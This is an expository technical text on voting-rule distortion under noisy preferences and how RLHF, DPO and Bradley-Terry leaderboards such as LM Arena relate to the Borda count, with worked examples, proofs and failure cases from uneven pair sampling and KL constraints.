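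Noise causes the second kind of loss, which occurs at any β. Suppose everyone values b at 1 and the other alternatives at 0. A voter ranks b first with probability e^β/(e^β + m − 1), so Random Dictator's distortion is 1 + (m − 1)/e^β. With 10,000 alternatives and β = ln 99, this is 102, even though the voters agree completely, because thousands of worthless alternatives each have a tiny chance of coming first. Borda easily elects b here, because b wins 99% of its comparisons with each rival. Alipour and Goyal's upper bound for Random Dictator is me^β.

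Plurality Veto was designed to limit the damage from split votes. Each voter puts a token on their first choice. The voters then take turns removing one token from their lowest-ranked alternative that still has any, and the alternative with the last token wins. Alipour and Goyal prove that the rule's distortion is at least β ln m/6 when the number of alternatives, m, is at least 10 and β lies between 2 ln β + 2 ln ln m and m/(3 ln m). With 400 alternatives, these conditions allow any β from about 7.8 to 22.2.

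In the construction, half the voters value the best alternative, b, at ½, but each of them also has a few favourites worth 1 and rarely ranks b first. The other half value b at 0 and everything else at slightly more than 0. With so many alternatives close together, even this small disadvantage puts b last noticeably often. With 400 alternatives and β = 10, b is first on about 0.15% of ballots and last on at least 0.33%. Every last place removes a token from b as long as b has one, so b is eliminated over a weak dislike that Borda would count as only a small deficit in each comparison.

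This bound exceeds Borda's upper limit of about β only when there are more than 400 alternatives (ln m > 6). It does not cover β = ln 99, because the conditions on β and m contradict each other at that value. The same lower bound holds under the same conditions for Pruned Plurality Veto, which first removes alternatives with very few first-place votes.

The table compares the results for exact rankings with those for random choices. The last column gives values for β = 10 and 1,000 alternatives.

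| Rule | Exact rankings, unit-sum utilities | Random choices, utilities from 0 to 1 | β = 10, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Unbounded | At most 2κ; close to β for large β | At most 10.0 |
| Copeland | Unbounded | At most 2κ; close to β for large β | At most 10.0 |
| Maximal lotteries | Unbounded | κ | At most 5.0 |
| Plurality | Order m² | At least about min(e^β, m)/2 − 1 | At least 499 |
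| Random Dictator | Order m^(3/2) | Close to m or more for very large β; at most me^β | At least 237 |
| Pruned Plurality Veto | Order m² | At least β ln m/6, under the conditions above | At least 11.5 |

Maximal lotteries have unbounded distortion with exact rankings because they always elect a Condorcet winner, even one that is nearly worthless, like b in the four-alternative profile. The figure for Random Dictator comes from the compromise construction with ε = 0.7.

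### Distances instead of utilities

All these results assume that choices depend on differences in utility. Metric distortion instead places voters and alternatives in a shared space, where a voter is worse off the farther away the winner is. Distortion is then the winner's average distance from the voters divided by the smallest average distance of any alternative.

Borda's metric distortion with exact votes can be as large as 2m − 1 for m alternatives, as an example on a line shows. Suppose the best alternative, b, is at position 0 and all the others are at 1. Most voters are at 0 and rank b first and w second. The remaining share f are just past the midpoint and rank w first and b last. Each voter at 0 gives b one point more than w, while each voter near the middle gives w m − 1 points more than b, despite being almost indifferent between them. So w wins once f exceeds 1/m. The average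 distance is about 1 − f/2 to w and f/2 to b, so the ratio is about 2/f − 1, which is 2m − 1 when f = 1/m. With ten alternatives the ratio is about 19, and Copeland would elect b, which about 90% of voters rank first.

Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, keep the positions fixed and make the votes random. They use Plackett-Luce rankings in which an alternative's strength is its distance from the voter raised to the power −θ, with θ above 1. A voter therefore prefers x to y with probability

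d(y)^θ/(d(x)^θ + d(y)^θ),

where d is the distance from that voter. A larger θ means less noise. Doubling all the distances leaves this probability unchanged, so θ cannot be translated into a value of β, which applies to differences.

The example on the line no longer works, because voters near the midpoint now choose almost at random. But Borda's distortion still grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ) when θ is above 2. This rate is √m at θ = 4 and approaches the linear rate for exact votes as θ increases. For θ up to 2, the distortion stays below a constant for any number of alternatives.

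Goyal and Sarmasarkar's lower-bound construction shows that, even under random comparisons, Borda can elect a much worse alternative than Copeland does. Take 100 alternatives and θ = 4. 94% of voters share a position with b, at distance 1 from w and 3.16 from the 98 other alternatives. The remaining 6% are at distance 3.16 from b and the 98, but only 2.16 from w. Voters in the large group nearly always rank w above the 98, so they give b only two points more than w on average. Voters in the small group give w 32 points more than b on average, because they rank w above each of the 98 more often than b. Borda therefore elects w, whose average distance from voters is 5.6 times b's, while Copeland elects b.

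Goyal and Sarmasarkar's general bound limits Copeland's distortion to 2 at θ = 2 and about 3.4 at θ = 4, for any number of alternatives m. The bound approaches 9 as the noise disappears, so it is not tight in that limit, since Copeland's distortion with exact votes is 5. Plurality's distortion still grows linearly with m. Random Dictator's distortion is 3 with exact votes but at least 1 + (m − 1)^(1/θ)/2 with noisy ones.

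Borda and Copeland have the same upper bound when choices follow differences in utility, but Copeland's guarantee is clearly better when they follow ratios of distances and voters are fairly accurate. Borda's independence from m therefore depends on how the noise varies with the strength of a preference, not only on the presence of noise.

### Alternatives drawn from the electorate

Like random votes, drawing the alternatives at random from the voters' positions rules out the example on the line, which has nine alternatives at a position with no voters. Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe use this model in *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates*, with voters who rank exactly by distance. Borda's expected distortion is then below a constant that depends on neither the space nor the number of alternatives, m. The expected distortion still grows linearly with m under plurality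 and under Veto, where each voter gives a point to every alternative except their last choice.

The proof uses a ball of radius r around the position with the smallest average distance, where r is large enough for the ball to contain most of the voters. When there are many alternatives, most of them also lie inside the ball. An alternative more than 3r from the centre is more than 2r from every voter in the ball, whereas the alternatives inside are at most 2r from those voters. Most voters therefore rank the distant alternative below most of the others. Its Borda score is then lower than the average score of the alternatives inside the ball, so it cannot win.

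Plurality ignores how voters rank the candidates below their first choice, because it gives second place and last place the same zero. Cheng and colleagues' condition concerns how points fall from the top of a long ballot to the bottom. The expected distortion is bounded if the points change somewhere in the middle, as they do under Borda, but unbounded if they stay constant throughout the middle at a value below the maximum. Approving the top half of the ballot also satisfies the condition, so Borda's equal steps are sufficient but not necessary.

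### Random utilities

A third approach makes the utilities random and keeps the votes exact. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) draw every voter's utility for every alternative independently from one distribution. They define average distortion as the expected welfare of the best alternative divided by the expected welfare of the winner.

Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that for every voting rule, including Borda, some distribution makes the average distortion grow in proportion to m. In their example, each utility is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and otherwise 0, so on average there is one positive utility in the whole electorate. With probability of at least 63%, some alternative has positive welfare. The voter who values that alternative ranks it first, but the other ballots are in random order, so that voter's ballot can't be distinguished from the rest. When there are enough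 voters, the winner's expected total utility is at most 4/m, so the average distortion is at least about 0.16m. If utilities are instead uniform between 0 and 1, even a rule that ignores the ballots has an average distortion of at most 2.

When utilities are independent uniform draws, Borda has the highest expected welfare of any voting rule. Gonczarowski and colleagues credit Boutilier and colleagues with showing that, when utilities are drawn independently from a known distribution, expected welfare is highest if each place in a voter's ranking scores the expected utility of an alternative in that place. With four uniform draws between 0 and 1, those scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The scores are equally spaced for any number of alternatives, so the rule is equivalent to Borda. Gonczarowski and colleagues add that, under mild conditions and with enough voters or alternatives, the rule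 with the highest expected welfare also comes close to the best possible expected distortion.

Other distributions require other points. When the distribution is unknown, Gonczarowski and colleagues propose binomial voting, which gives 15, 11, 5 and 1 points to four ranked alternatives. These points are proportional to the expected utility at each rank if each alternative's utility is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For any distribution between 0 and 1 with median ν, the rule achieves at least a fraction ν/2 of the best possible expected welfare.

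Binomial voting and Borda both elect b in the four-alternative profile, where b is second on all three ballots. Binomial voting gives b 33 points and each rival 21. If utilities are independent and uniform, b is the right choice, because its expected total is 1.8 and each rival's is 1.4. The utilities that make b almost worthless are possible under this distribution but very unlikely.

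## Why Bradley-Terry reward maximisation picks the Borda winner

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models on people's comparisons, can be viewed as an election. The alternatives are the possible replies to one prompt, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over them. Under idealised conditions, RLHF elects the Borda winner.

The method has two steps.

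1. Fit a number r(x), called the reward, to each alternative x by maximum likelihood. The analyst supposes that a single Bradley-Terry chooser gave all the answers, preferring x to y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), and looks for the rewards that make the observed answers most probable.
2. Choose the policy π with the highest expected reward, Σ π(x)r(x).

The reward model has no separate inverse temperature β because rewards can be of any size. If one person with utilities u had given all the answers, the fitted rewards would be βu(x) plus a constant. When many people with different tastes answer, the rewards describe what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user, whose tastes may match nobody's.

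Developers usually add a penalty to the second step to keep the policy close to the original model. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the alternative with the highest reward.

### The proof

Suppose that comparisons are unlimited and that both members of each pair are independent draws from μ. The average log-likelihood of the answers is then

Σ μ(x)μ(y) p(x≻y) ln σ(r(x) − r(y)),

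summed over all x and y. At the maximum, its derivative with respect to each reward is zero.

1. Every pair that contains x and another alternative y enters the sum twice, once in each order. Since the derivative of ln σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), the two terms together contribute μ(x)μ(y)[p(x≻y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))] to the derivative with respect to r(x).
2. Adding these contributions over all y, setting the total to zero and dividing by μ(x) gives

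   Σ μ(y)σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ μ(y)p(x≻y) = BC(x).

The comparison of x with itself adds μ(x)/2 to both sides.
3. Let F(t) = Σ μ(y)σ(t − r(y)). This function is the same for every alternative and increases with t. The condition in step 2 is F(r(x)) = BC(x), so one alternative has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

F(t) is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for an alternative with reward t against a random opponent. Maximum likelihood therefore reproduces each alternative's overall win rate exactly, even if the fitted model mispredicts individual pairs.

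Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result for RLHF in 2023, assuming a finite set of alternatives, unlimited comparisons, equal sampling of all pairs and a separate, unrestricted reward for each alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, which gives the proof for a general μ, traces the condition in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking players in a tournament. It credits Anderson and colleagues with stating the link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009.

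The proof uses only the win rates, so it makes no assumption about how people choose and works for exact rankings as well as for Bradley-Terry choices. The Bradley-Terry assumption about individuals matters for the distortion bounds, which limit how bad the Borda winner can be.

The proof requires the likelihood to have a maximum at finite rewards. There is no such maximum if one group of alternatives wins every comparison against all the others, because lowering the others' rewards further always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a small penalty on the squared rewards. When all pairs are equally common, the penalty adds a term proportional to t to F(t), which still increases, so the order remains Borda's. When μ is uneven, the same argument works if each squared reward is weighted by μ(x).

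### Fitting the colour ballots

The five voters who chose a colour gave 7 Borda points to red, 6 to blue and 2 to green. With equal weight on every pair, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, with green set to 0 by convention. (The worked figures here and below are original calculations.) Green never beats red, but the fitted rewards are still finite because green sometimes beats blue and blue sometimes beats red.

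| Comparison | Share in the data | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts that red usually beats blue, but three of the five voters prefer blue. All three predictions are wrong by 18 percentage points, and each colour's two errors cancel out, so red's two win rates add up to 140% in both columns and blue's add up to 120%.

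Without green, the model would fit the data perfectly, and blue's reward would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above red's. Adding green puts red's reward 0.31 above blue's. Red always beats green but blue does not, and a single reward scale can reflect this only by giving red a higher reward.

The rewards put the alternatives in the same order as Borda scores do, but their sizes are not Borda scores. On the colour ballots, the rewards and Borda scores happen to be almost proportional, since red leads blue by one point and blue leads green by four. If everyone in another population valued three alternatives at 1, 0.9 and 0, with β = 10, the fitted rewards would be 10, 9 and 0, so the gap between the first two would be a ninth of the gap between the last two. The Borda scores would be 0.74, 0.59 and 0.17, so the first gap would be more than a third of the second.

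### The penalised policy

These sizes matter once the second step includes a penalty. Write π_ref for the reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this training. The usual measure of how far a policy π has moved from it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference chooses each of three colours equally often, a policy that always chooses red has a divergence of ln 3, or about 1.10. The penalised problem is to maximise

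Σ π(x)r(x) − λKL(π‖π_ref),

where a larger λ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Its solution is

π*(x) = π_ref(x)e^(r(x)/λ)/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(x) = λ ln(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in the penalised problem turns the quantity to be maximised into

λ ln Z − λKL(π‖π*).

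The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*. Gölz and colleagues also show that penalising the divergence is equivalent to setting a strict limit on it, if λ is chosen to match the limit.

With a uniform reference, the colour ballots lead to the following policies.

| λ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
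| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | Almost 0 |

As λ falls towards zero, red's share tends to 1. At any positive λ, an alternative's Borda rank determines only how much its probability changes relative to the others, so the Borda winner need not be the most likely reply. For example, if the reference chooses blue 98% of the time and red and green 1% each, red's share is 18% at λ = 0.1 and 82% at λ = 0.05.

The size of the rewards matters, as a method called IPO shows. Gölz and colleagues note that IPO optimises the Borda score directly. Without a penalty, it picks the same winner as RLHF. With a uniform reference and λ = 0.1, however, replacing rewards with Borda scores gives red 65% instead of 95%.

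Alternatives with equal Borda scores receive equal rewards. If two tie for first place, every mixture of the two is optimal without a penalty. With a penalty, the policy approaches the mixture that keeps their relative probabilities from the reference as λ shrinks to 0. If all the alternatives tie, as in a symmetric majority cycle, the penalised policy equals the reference for every λ. But in a finite sample, chance will usually give one alternative a slight lead, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that training would favour it for no good reason. At λ = 0.01, a lead of 0.05 in reward over a rival multiplies its odds relative to that rival by e^5, or about 148.

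An alternative that the reference never produces keeps probability zero, however high its reward, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite. The penalised policy then approaches the alternative with the highest Borda score among those the reference can produce. If such an excluded alternative is also missing from the comparisons, the data give no information about its reward.

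### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two steps. It fits the policy itself to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, using

r̂(x) = λ ln(π(x)/π_ref(x))

in place of the reward. Papers on the method usually write β for this λ, but it has nothing to do with the inverse temperature of people's choices.

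In the idealised setting, DPO and penalised RLHF have the same optimum. Each set of rewards r corresponds to one policy, π_ref(x)e^(r(x)/λ)/Z, for which r̂(x) = r(x) − λ ln Z. The likelihood depends only on differences between rewards, so the constant λ ln Z cancels. Choosing the most likely rewards and then computing the penalised policy therefore gives the same result as choosing the most likely policy directly. On the colour ballots with λ = 1, DPO also gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%.

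Gölz and colleagues show that this argument holds even when people disagree. It requires that the policy can assign any probabilities to the replies, that the reference gives each reply a nonzero probability, and that training reaches the exact maximum. A real language model meets these conditions only approximately, so the two methods can produce different policies in practice.

### Reward models with shared parameters

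The proof gives every alternative its own adjustable reward. In practice, a reward model is a neural network that scores replies to many prompts using the same parameters, so changing one reply's reward also changes the rewards of others. Sharing parameters lets the model score replies that nobody has compared, but the reply with the highest reward may then not be the Borda winner.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear rewards, where each alternative's reward is a weighted sum of its known features. They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting with these rewards can rank y above x even when every voter prefers x to y. Borda never does this, because x gets more points than y on every ballot. The failure also occurs with many other loss functions.

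In a small hypothetical example of how this happens, four alternatives have two features each, and each voter's utility is also a weighted sum of those features.

| Alternative | Features | Rank for 55% of voters | Rank for 45% of voters | Borda points per 100 voters | Fitted linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (6, 5) | 1 | 4 | 165 | 0.25 |
| b | (5, 5) | 2 | 3 | 155 | 0.16 |
| c | (0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 90 | 0 |
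| d | (0, 0.01) | 3 | 1 | 190 | −0.0006 |

Alternative d is the Borda winner and all voters prefer it to c, yet the linear reward ranks it last. With exact comparisons and all pairs equally common, the best-fitting weights are about 0.09 on the first feature and −0.06 on the second. Only the first feature distinguishes a from b, and a wins 55% of their comparisons, so that feature gets a positive weight. With that weight alone, b's reward would be 0.45 higher than c's, which would predict that b wins 61% of their comparisons, when the true share is 55%. A negative weight on the second feature corrects this but also puts d below c. The unanimous preference for d over c has almost no influence on the fit because the two alternatives have nearly identical features.

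Ge and colleagues state more generally that no linear rule can reproduce Borda. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that later work found the same violation of unanimity in richer classes of reward model. These results prove that failures can occur, but they do not establish how often a large neural network reverses a unanimous preference.

A flexible model can learn rewards that closely match Borda scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues found in an experiment with synthetic data. Their alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1. Every number a below 0.8 has utility a. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is either 2a or 0, depending on a coin toss whose result is not given to the reward model. Every number a therefore has average utility a, which makes 1 the best alternative. But numbers just below 0.8 win about 90% of their comparisons, while 1 wins only about 55%, because it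 loses to nearly everything when its utility is 0. The learned rewards closely matched the Borda scores and diverged from average utility.

### Which guarantees carry over

If every alternative has its own reward, the pairs are drawn independently, and there is no penalty, then RLHF has the same distortion bounds as Borda. So does DPO in the limit as λ tends to zero.

The bounds also apply to some rankings of language models. Gölz and colleagues discuss LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, which uses its users' votes to fit one Bradley-Terry score per model. Under the same sampling assumption, the top-ranked model is the Borda winner. When β is large, another model on the list could be nearly β times as useful to the average user.

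The bounds concern only the single alternative with the highest reward, so they don't apply to a penalised policy, which also depends on how far apart the rewards are. They also require the two members of each pair to be sampled independently. If the rewards are restricted, as in the example with features, the alternative with the highest reward may not be the Borda winner.

The fitted rewards also depend on how the data is processed before fitting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that many developers collect several answers about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every win rate is then 0 or 1, so an alternative's Borda score with equal weights is the number of its majority victories. The fitted rewards therefore follow Copeland's order, which puts blue first on the colour ballots.

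### The objection from majority rule

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that an alignment method should respect a majority, and that RLHF does not on the colour ballots. Three of the five voters rank blue first, yet a policy trained with a weak penalty nearly always answers red. They also object that whether red or blue wins depends on green, even though green can't win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add that people who know how the rule works may have a reason to answer dishonestly. If blue's three supporters claimed to prefer green to red, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4.

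A utilitarian can reply that a majority's preference may be weak. In the earlier case where blue's supporters value red almost as much as blue, overriding the majority is better for the group as a whole. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda winner as a compromise with broad support, and red fits because no voter ranks it last. Critics of Borda answer that choosing compromises favours bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

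Overriding a majority can be right, as the reply shows, but Borda may also override a majority that cares more than the minority. In the earlier case where blue's supporters care strongly and the other two voters barely care, the average utilities are 0.14 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.04 for green. A uniform reference policy gives the voters an average utility of 0.26. Training on their exact preferences raises this to 0.30 at λ = 1 but lowers it to 0.16 at λ = 0.1, because the policy nearly always chooses red at that setting.

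Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda can disagree with average utility even when a majority prefers the alternative with higher average utility in every pair. In their example, with utilities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, 60% of people value a at 1 and the rest value it at 0. Everyone values c at 0.2. 90% of people value b at 0.3, and the other 10%, all of whom value a at 0, value b at 0.1. The average utilities are 0.6 for a, 0.28 for b and 0.2 for c. Alternative a beats each rival with 60% of the vote, but b beats c with 90%, which gives b the highest Borda score. The fitted reward is therefore highest for b, even though both majority vote and average utility favour a.

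Random comparisons change the result in all of these cases. With Bradley-Terry choices at β = ln 99, a wins 69% of its comparisons in the last example and b only 46%, because b's advantage over c is small and many people now choose c over b. When blue's supporters only slightly prefer it to red, red wins 63% of the comparisons between the two, and so becomes the majority winner as well as the Borda winner. When blue's supporters strongly prefer it, blue is both the majority winner and the Borda winner. The majority of answers can therefore differ from the majority of people, since people with weak preferences often answer against them.

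The utilitarian reply still doesn't make Borda the best rule for limiting the worst-case loss of average utility. Maximal lotteries, the rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer, have lower worst-case distortion and also respect majorities in the comparison data.

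## Uneven sampling of pairs and limits on the policy

The distortion bounds for RLHF require that pairs be drawn independently from one distribution μ and that the policy be able to move all its probability to the alternative with the highest reward. If pairs are sampled differently, the alternative with the highest reward may be far worse than any Borda winner could be. If a KL constraint prevents the policy from moving to the Borda winner, it is limited to the remaining alternatives, which the fitted rewards may rank badly.

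### Where the Borda proof breaks

Let ν(x, y) be the probability that a comparison involves x and y, in either order. Whatever these probabilities are, the rewards that maximise the likelihood satisfy, for every x,

Σ ν(x, y)σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ ν(x, y)p(x≻y),

where both sums run over all alternatives y other than x. The fitted model therefore still reproduces each alternative's total share of wins. If the pairs are independent draws, ν(x, y) is proportional to μ(x)μ(y), and dividing by μ(x) leaves the weights μ(y), which are the same for every x. All alternatives then face the same mix of opponents, so a higher win rate implies a higher reward. With arbitrary pair frequencies, the weights depend on x. An alternative that mostly meets strong opponents may then get a higher reward than one that wins more often against weak opponents.

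This adjustment is useful when a single Bradley-Terry scale describes all the win rates. The true rewards then satisfy the condition term by term, so maximum likelihood recovers them from any pair frequencies, as long as the comparisons connect all the alternatives. But when people disagree, usually no single scale fits every pair, and the pair frequencies determine which pairs the model gets wrong.

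On the colour ballots, red has the highest reward when all pairs are equally common. Suppose that red meets blue more often and the two pairs with green share the remaining comparisons equally. Blue then gets the highest reward as soon as red against blue makes up more than half of the data. (The worked figures here and below are original calculations.)

With three alternatives, independent draws can reproduce any positive pair frequencies. For example, drawing red and blue with probability 40% each and green with 20% makes half of the comparisons between different colours red against blue. The Borda winner for some μ therefore still gets the highest reward. If people make Bradley-Terry choices, the distortion bounds hold, and losses can exceed them only when there are at least four alternatives.

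### A chain of narrow wins

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with enough alternatives and arbitrary pair frequencies, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit at any fixed β. The population in their proof consists of three groups of equal size. The alternatives form a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, …, and nearly all comparisons are between neighbours.

1. Everyone values a₁ at ⅓.
2. To construct the next alternative, take the group that likes the current one most and reduce its utility to 0. If groups tie, any of them will do.
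3. If that group lost g, raise the utility of each of the other two groups by g/2 − (1/β) ln(1 + tanh³(βg/4)). Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which lies between 0 and 1 for positive arguments.

The two gains together are smaller than the loss, so average utility falls at every step. Yet each new alternative narrowly beats the one before it, because the logistic curve flattens as utility differences grow, and two moderate gains produce more wins than one large loss takes away. At β = ln 99, the sequence begins as follows.

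| Alternative | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate over the previous alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.326 | 50.7% |
| a₃ | 0.218 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.308 | 51.9% |
| a₄ | 0.514 | 0.296 | 0 | 0.270 | 54.3% |
| a₅ | 0 | 0.523 | 0.227 | 0.250 | 52.2% |

Since almost all the data come from neighbouring pairs, the fitted model reproduces these win rates almost exactly, and the reward rises at every step. The reward of a₅ is 0.37 higher than that of a₁, which implies that a₅ would beat a₁ in 59% of comparisons. The true figure is 42%, but the data hardly ever include that pair. If all pairs were equally common, the Borda scores would fall from 54% for a₁ to 45% for a₅, in the same order as average utility and the opposite order to the fitted rewards.

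The rewards don't even follow the alternatives' shares of wins in the data. When only neighbours are compared, and each neighbouring pair equally often, a₃ wins 48.8% of its comparisons, the lowest share of the five, but has the third-highest reward.

With five alternatives, the best is only 1.33 times as good as the one RLHF selects. The ratio is about 1.9 with ten alternatives, 6 with a hundred and 62 with ten thousand. A hundred alternatives are therefore enough for the ratio to exceed 4.69, the upper bound for independently drawn pairs at this β. For long sequences, the ratio is roughly 0.14β√m.

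The proof that the loss is unbounded relies on how much average utility must fall at each step. If the current average is U, the next one is lower by at least

(2/(3β)) ln(1 + tanh³(βU/4)).

The averages decrease but never become negative, so the decreases must shrink to zero. This is possible only if U tends to zero, while the average of a₁ stays at ⅓. The KL constraint does not affect the result, because Gölz and colleagues make it loose enough to allow every policy.

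A developer who tested each new version of a model only against its predecessor would collect data with this pattern of pairs. Every version could win its test while the versions became steadily less useful to the average user. For that to happen, the utilities would also have to change in an unusual way, with each new version much less useful to the group that liked the last one most.

Maximal lotteries avoid the problem because they use the margin of each pair, however rarely the pair is sampled. For the five alternatives in the table, the lottery chooses a₁ with probability 31%, a₂ with 57% and a₃ with 12%. Its expected utility is about 2% below that of a₁.

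Some common ways of collecting comparisons preserve the Borda link. For example, if people rank random batches of r replies and every batch is equally likely, all pairs appear equally often, as they do with independent draws from a uniform μ.

### Model leaderboards

Rankings of language models often compare some pairs much more often than others. In May 2025, Gölz and colleagues described LM Arena as adaptively giving extra comparisons to new and highly ranked models. In their analysis, a model's utility is its value to a random user with a random prompt, so disagreement includes differences between tasks as well as between people. For example, one model may be better at programming and another at fiction.

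The independence condition allows some models to be compared more often than others, since μ may be uneven. It fails if the choice of opponent depends on the model, for example if a new model is mainly compared with the current leaders. It can also fail if the sampling weights change over time. Independent draws from one distribution in January and another in June generally give combined pair frequencies that no single μ would produce.

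If three models had the same win rates as the three colours, an operator who compared every pair equally often at first would rank red first. If the system then matched the two leaders with each other in more than half of the comparisons, blue would overtake red, although nobody's preferences had changed. The new order is not obviously worse, because blue is the majority's favourite. The example shows only that the ranking depends partly on how the operator matches the models.

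Gölz and colleagues call it concerning that the loss could be unbounded for some pair distributions, but they do not estimate the error in any published ranking. In their theorem, they choose both the utilities and the pair frequencies to make the loss large, and there is no evident reason for a leaderboard to match both. They leave open whether adaptive sampling biases rankings systematically, and whether maximal lotteries or Copeland would be more robust.

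An operator with enough votes could check part of this by comparing each pair's observed win rate with the fitted one, and by refitting the scores with equal weight on every pair. If refitting barely changes the order, the original pair frequencies matter little. These checks would not detect Borda's ordinary distortion, because populations with different average utilities can produce the same win rates.

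### When the policy cannot reach the Borda winner

A KL constraint creates a different problem, which can occur even when all pairs are independent draws. If the reference policy almost never produces the Borda winner, a policy that must stay close to the reference cannot choose it often. The outcome then depends on how the rewards order the alternatives that the policy can choose often.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss against the best policy that satisfies the same constraint, so a method is not penalized merely because the constraint rules out a better policy. They show that RLHF's distortion can still grow exponentially in β. The result also applies to DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this setting.

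Their construction has three kinds of alternative, a, b and c. A minority, with a share of 10/(10 + e^β), values only b. The majority values c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0. The table gives the values at β = ln 99.

| Group | Share of population | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 9.2% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 90.8% | 0.218 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.198 | 0.092 | 0.908 |

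The best alternative, c, is also the Borda winner. Of the other two, a is 2.15 times as good as b on average and wins 66% of their comparisons. But comparisons between a and b are rare, because μ draws c far more often than either. In the full proof, c stands for at least 4e^β identical alternatives, and μ is uniform.

When nearly all comparisons involve c, the rewards of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Alternative b wins 10.0% of its comparisons with c and a wins only 7.0%, so b gets the higher reward. The reward difference of 0.39 implies that b would win about 60% of its comparisons with a, but its true win rate is 34%.

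The majority's preference for a over b almost disappears in comparisons with c because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its extremes. A member of the majority chooses a over b 73% of the time, 23 percentage points above an even split. That person likes c much more than either, and chooses a over c 2.7% of the time and b over c 1% of the time, a difference of less than 2 points. Members of the minority choose b over c 99% of the time and a over c half the time. Their preference for b over a therefore remains large in comparisons with c, which allows a small minority to put b ahead.

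The reference policy gives c a very small probability ε and divides the rest equally between a and b. The constraint allows a KL divergence of up to 1. Moving all the probability to either a or b costs about ln 2, or 0.69, so both moves are possible. When ε is small enough, c can receive only a negligible probability. RLHF then chooses b almost every time, while the best permitted policy chooses a. The ratio of their average utilities tends to

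U(a)/U(b) = e^β/(10β).

This gives 2.2 at β = ln 99, 220 at β = 10 and about 2.4 million at β = 20. The growth is exponential because, among the majority, a's advantage over b in comparisons against c shrinks in proportion to e^(−β). A minority whose share shrinks at the same rate can still reverse the order of a and b, and that share is also b's average utility.

The published group sizes make the proof simple but do not give the largest possible loss at moderate β. At β = ln 99, b still does better than a against c when the minority is reduced to 3.4%, and a is then 6.2 times as good as b. This loss exceeds 4.69, Borda's upper bound without a constraint, but it requires μ to draw c more than 800 times as often as a.

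The exponential loss also requires an extremely small ε, because c is so much better than b that even a small probability of c helps a great deal. When almost all comparisons involve c, RLHF with β = 10 and a KL limit of 1 has the following distortion in this population.

| Reference probability of c | Ratio of the best permitted average utility to RLHF's |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.2 |
| 10^(−20) | 3.6 |
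| 10^(−100) | 55 |
| 10^(−1000) | 170 |
| Limit as it tends to zero | 220 |

When ε is one in a million, RLHF can still raise the probability of c to about 9%, and c then provides most of the policy's average utility. Here c stands for every reply of its kind, so its probability can be far larger than that of a single long reply, which may well be 10^(−100) under a language model. A reference policy that almost never produces any reply of this kind must differ greatly from the source of the compared replies.

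### When the training pairs resemble the reference policy

Gölz and colleagues noted that their construction depends on a large difference between μ and π_ref. They left open how large RLHF's distortion is when the two are equal, as they would be if the developer drew both replies in every comparison from the reference model. In 2025, their only lower bound for that case was the one for Borda, which is close to β when β is large.

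Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026) that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF. They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the log density ratio between μ and π_ref. If μ draws some reply 1,000 times as often as π_ref does, B must be at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which usually means capping rewards at a fixed limit. They prove upper and lower bounds on the distortion for several ranges of the KL penalty's strength. In a range they call representative, and under the Bradley-Terry model, the distortion is of the order of βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. If μ and π_ref are the same, it is O(β). With one comparison per person, no method can achieve a better order, because the general lower bound of κ also grows in proportion to β when β is large.

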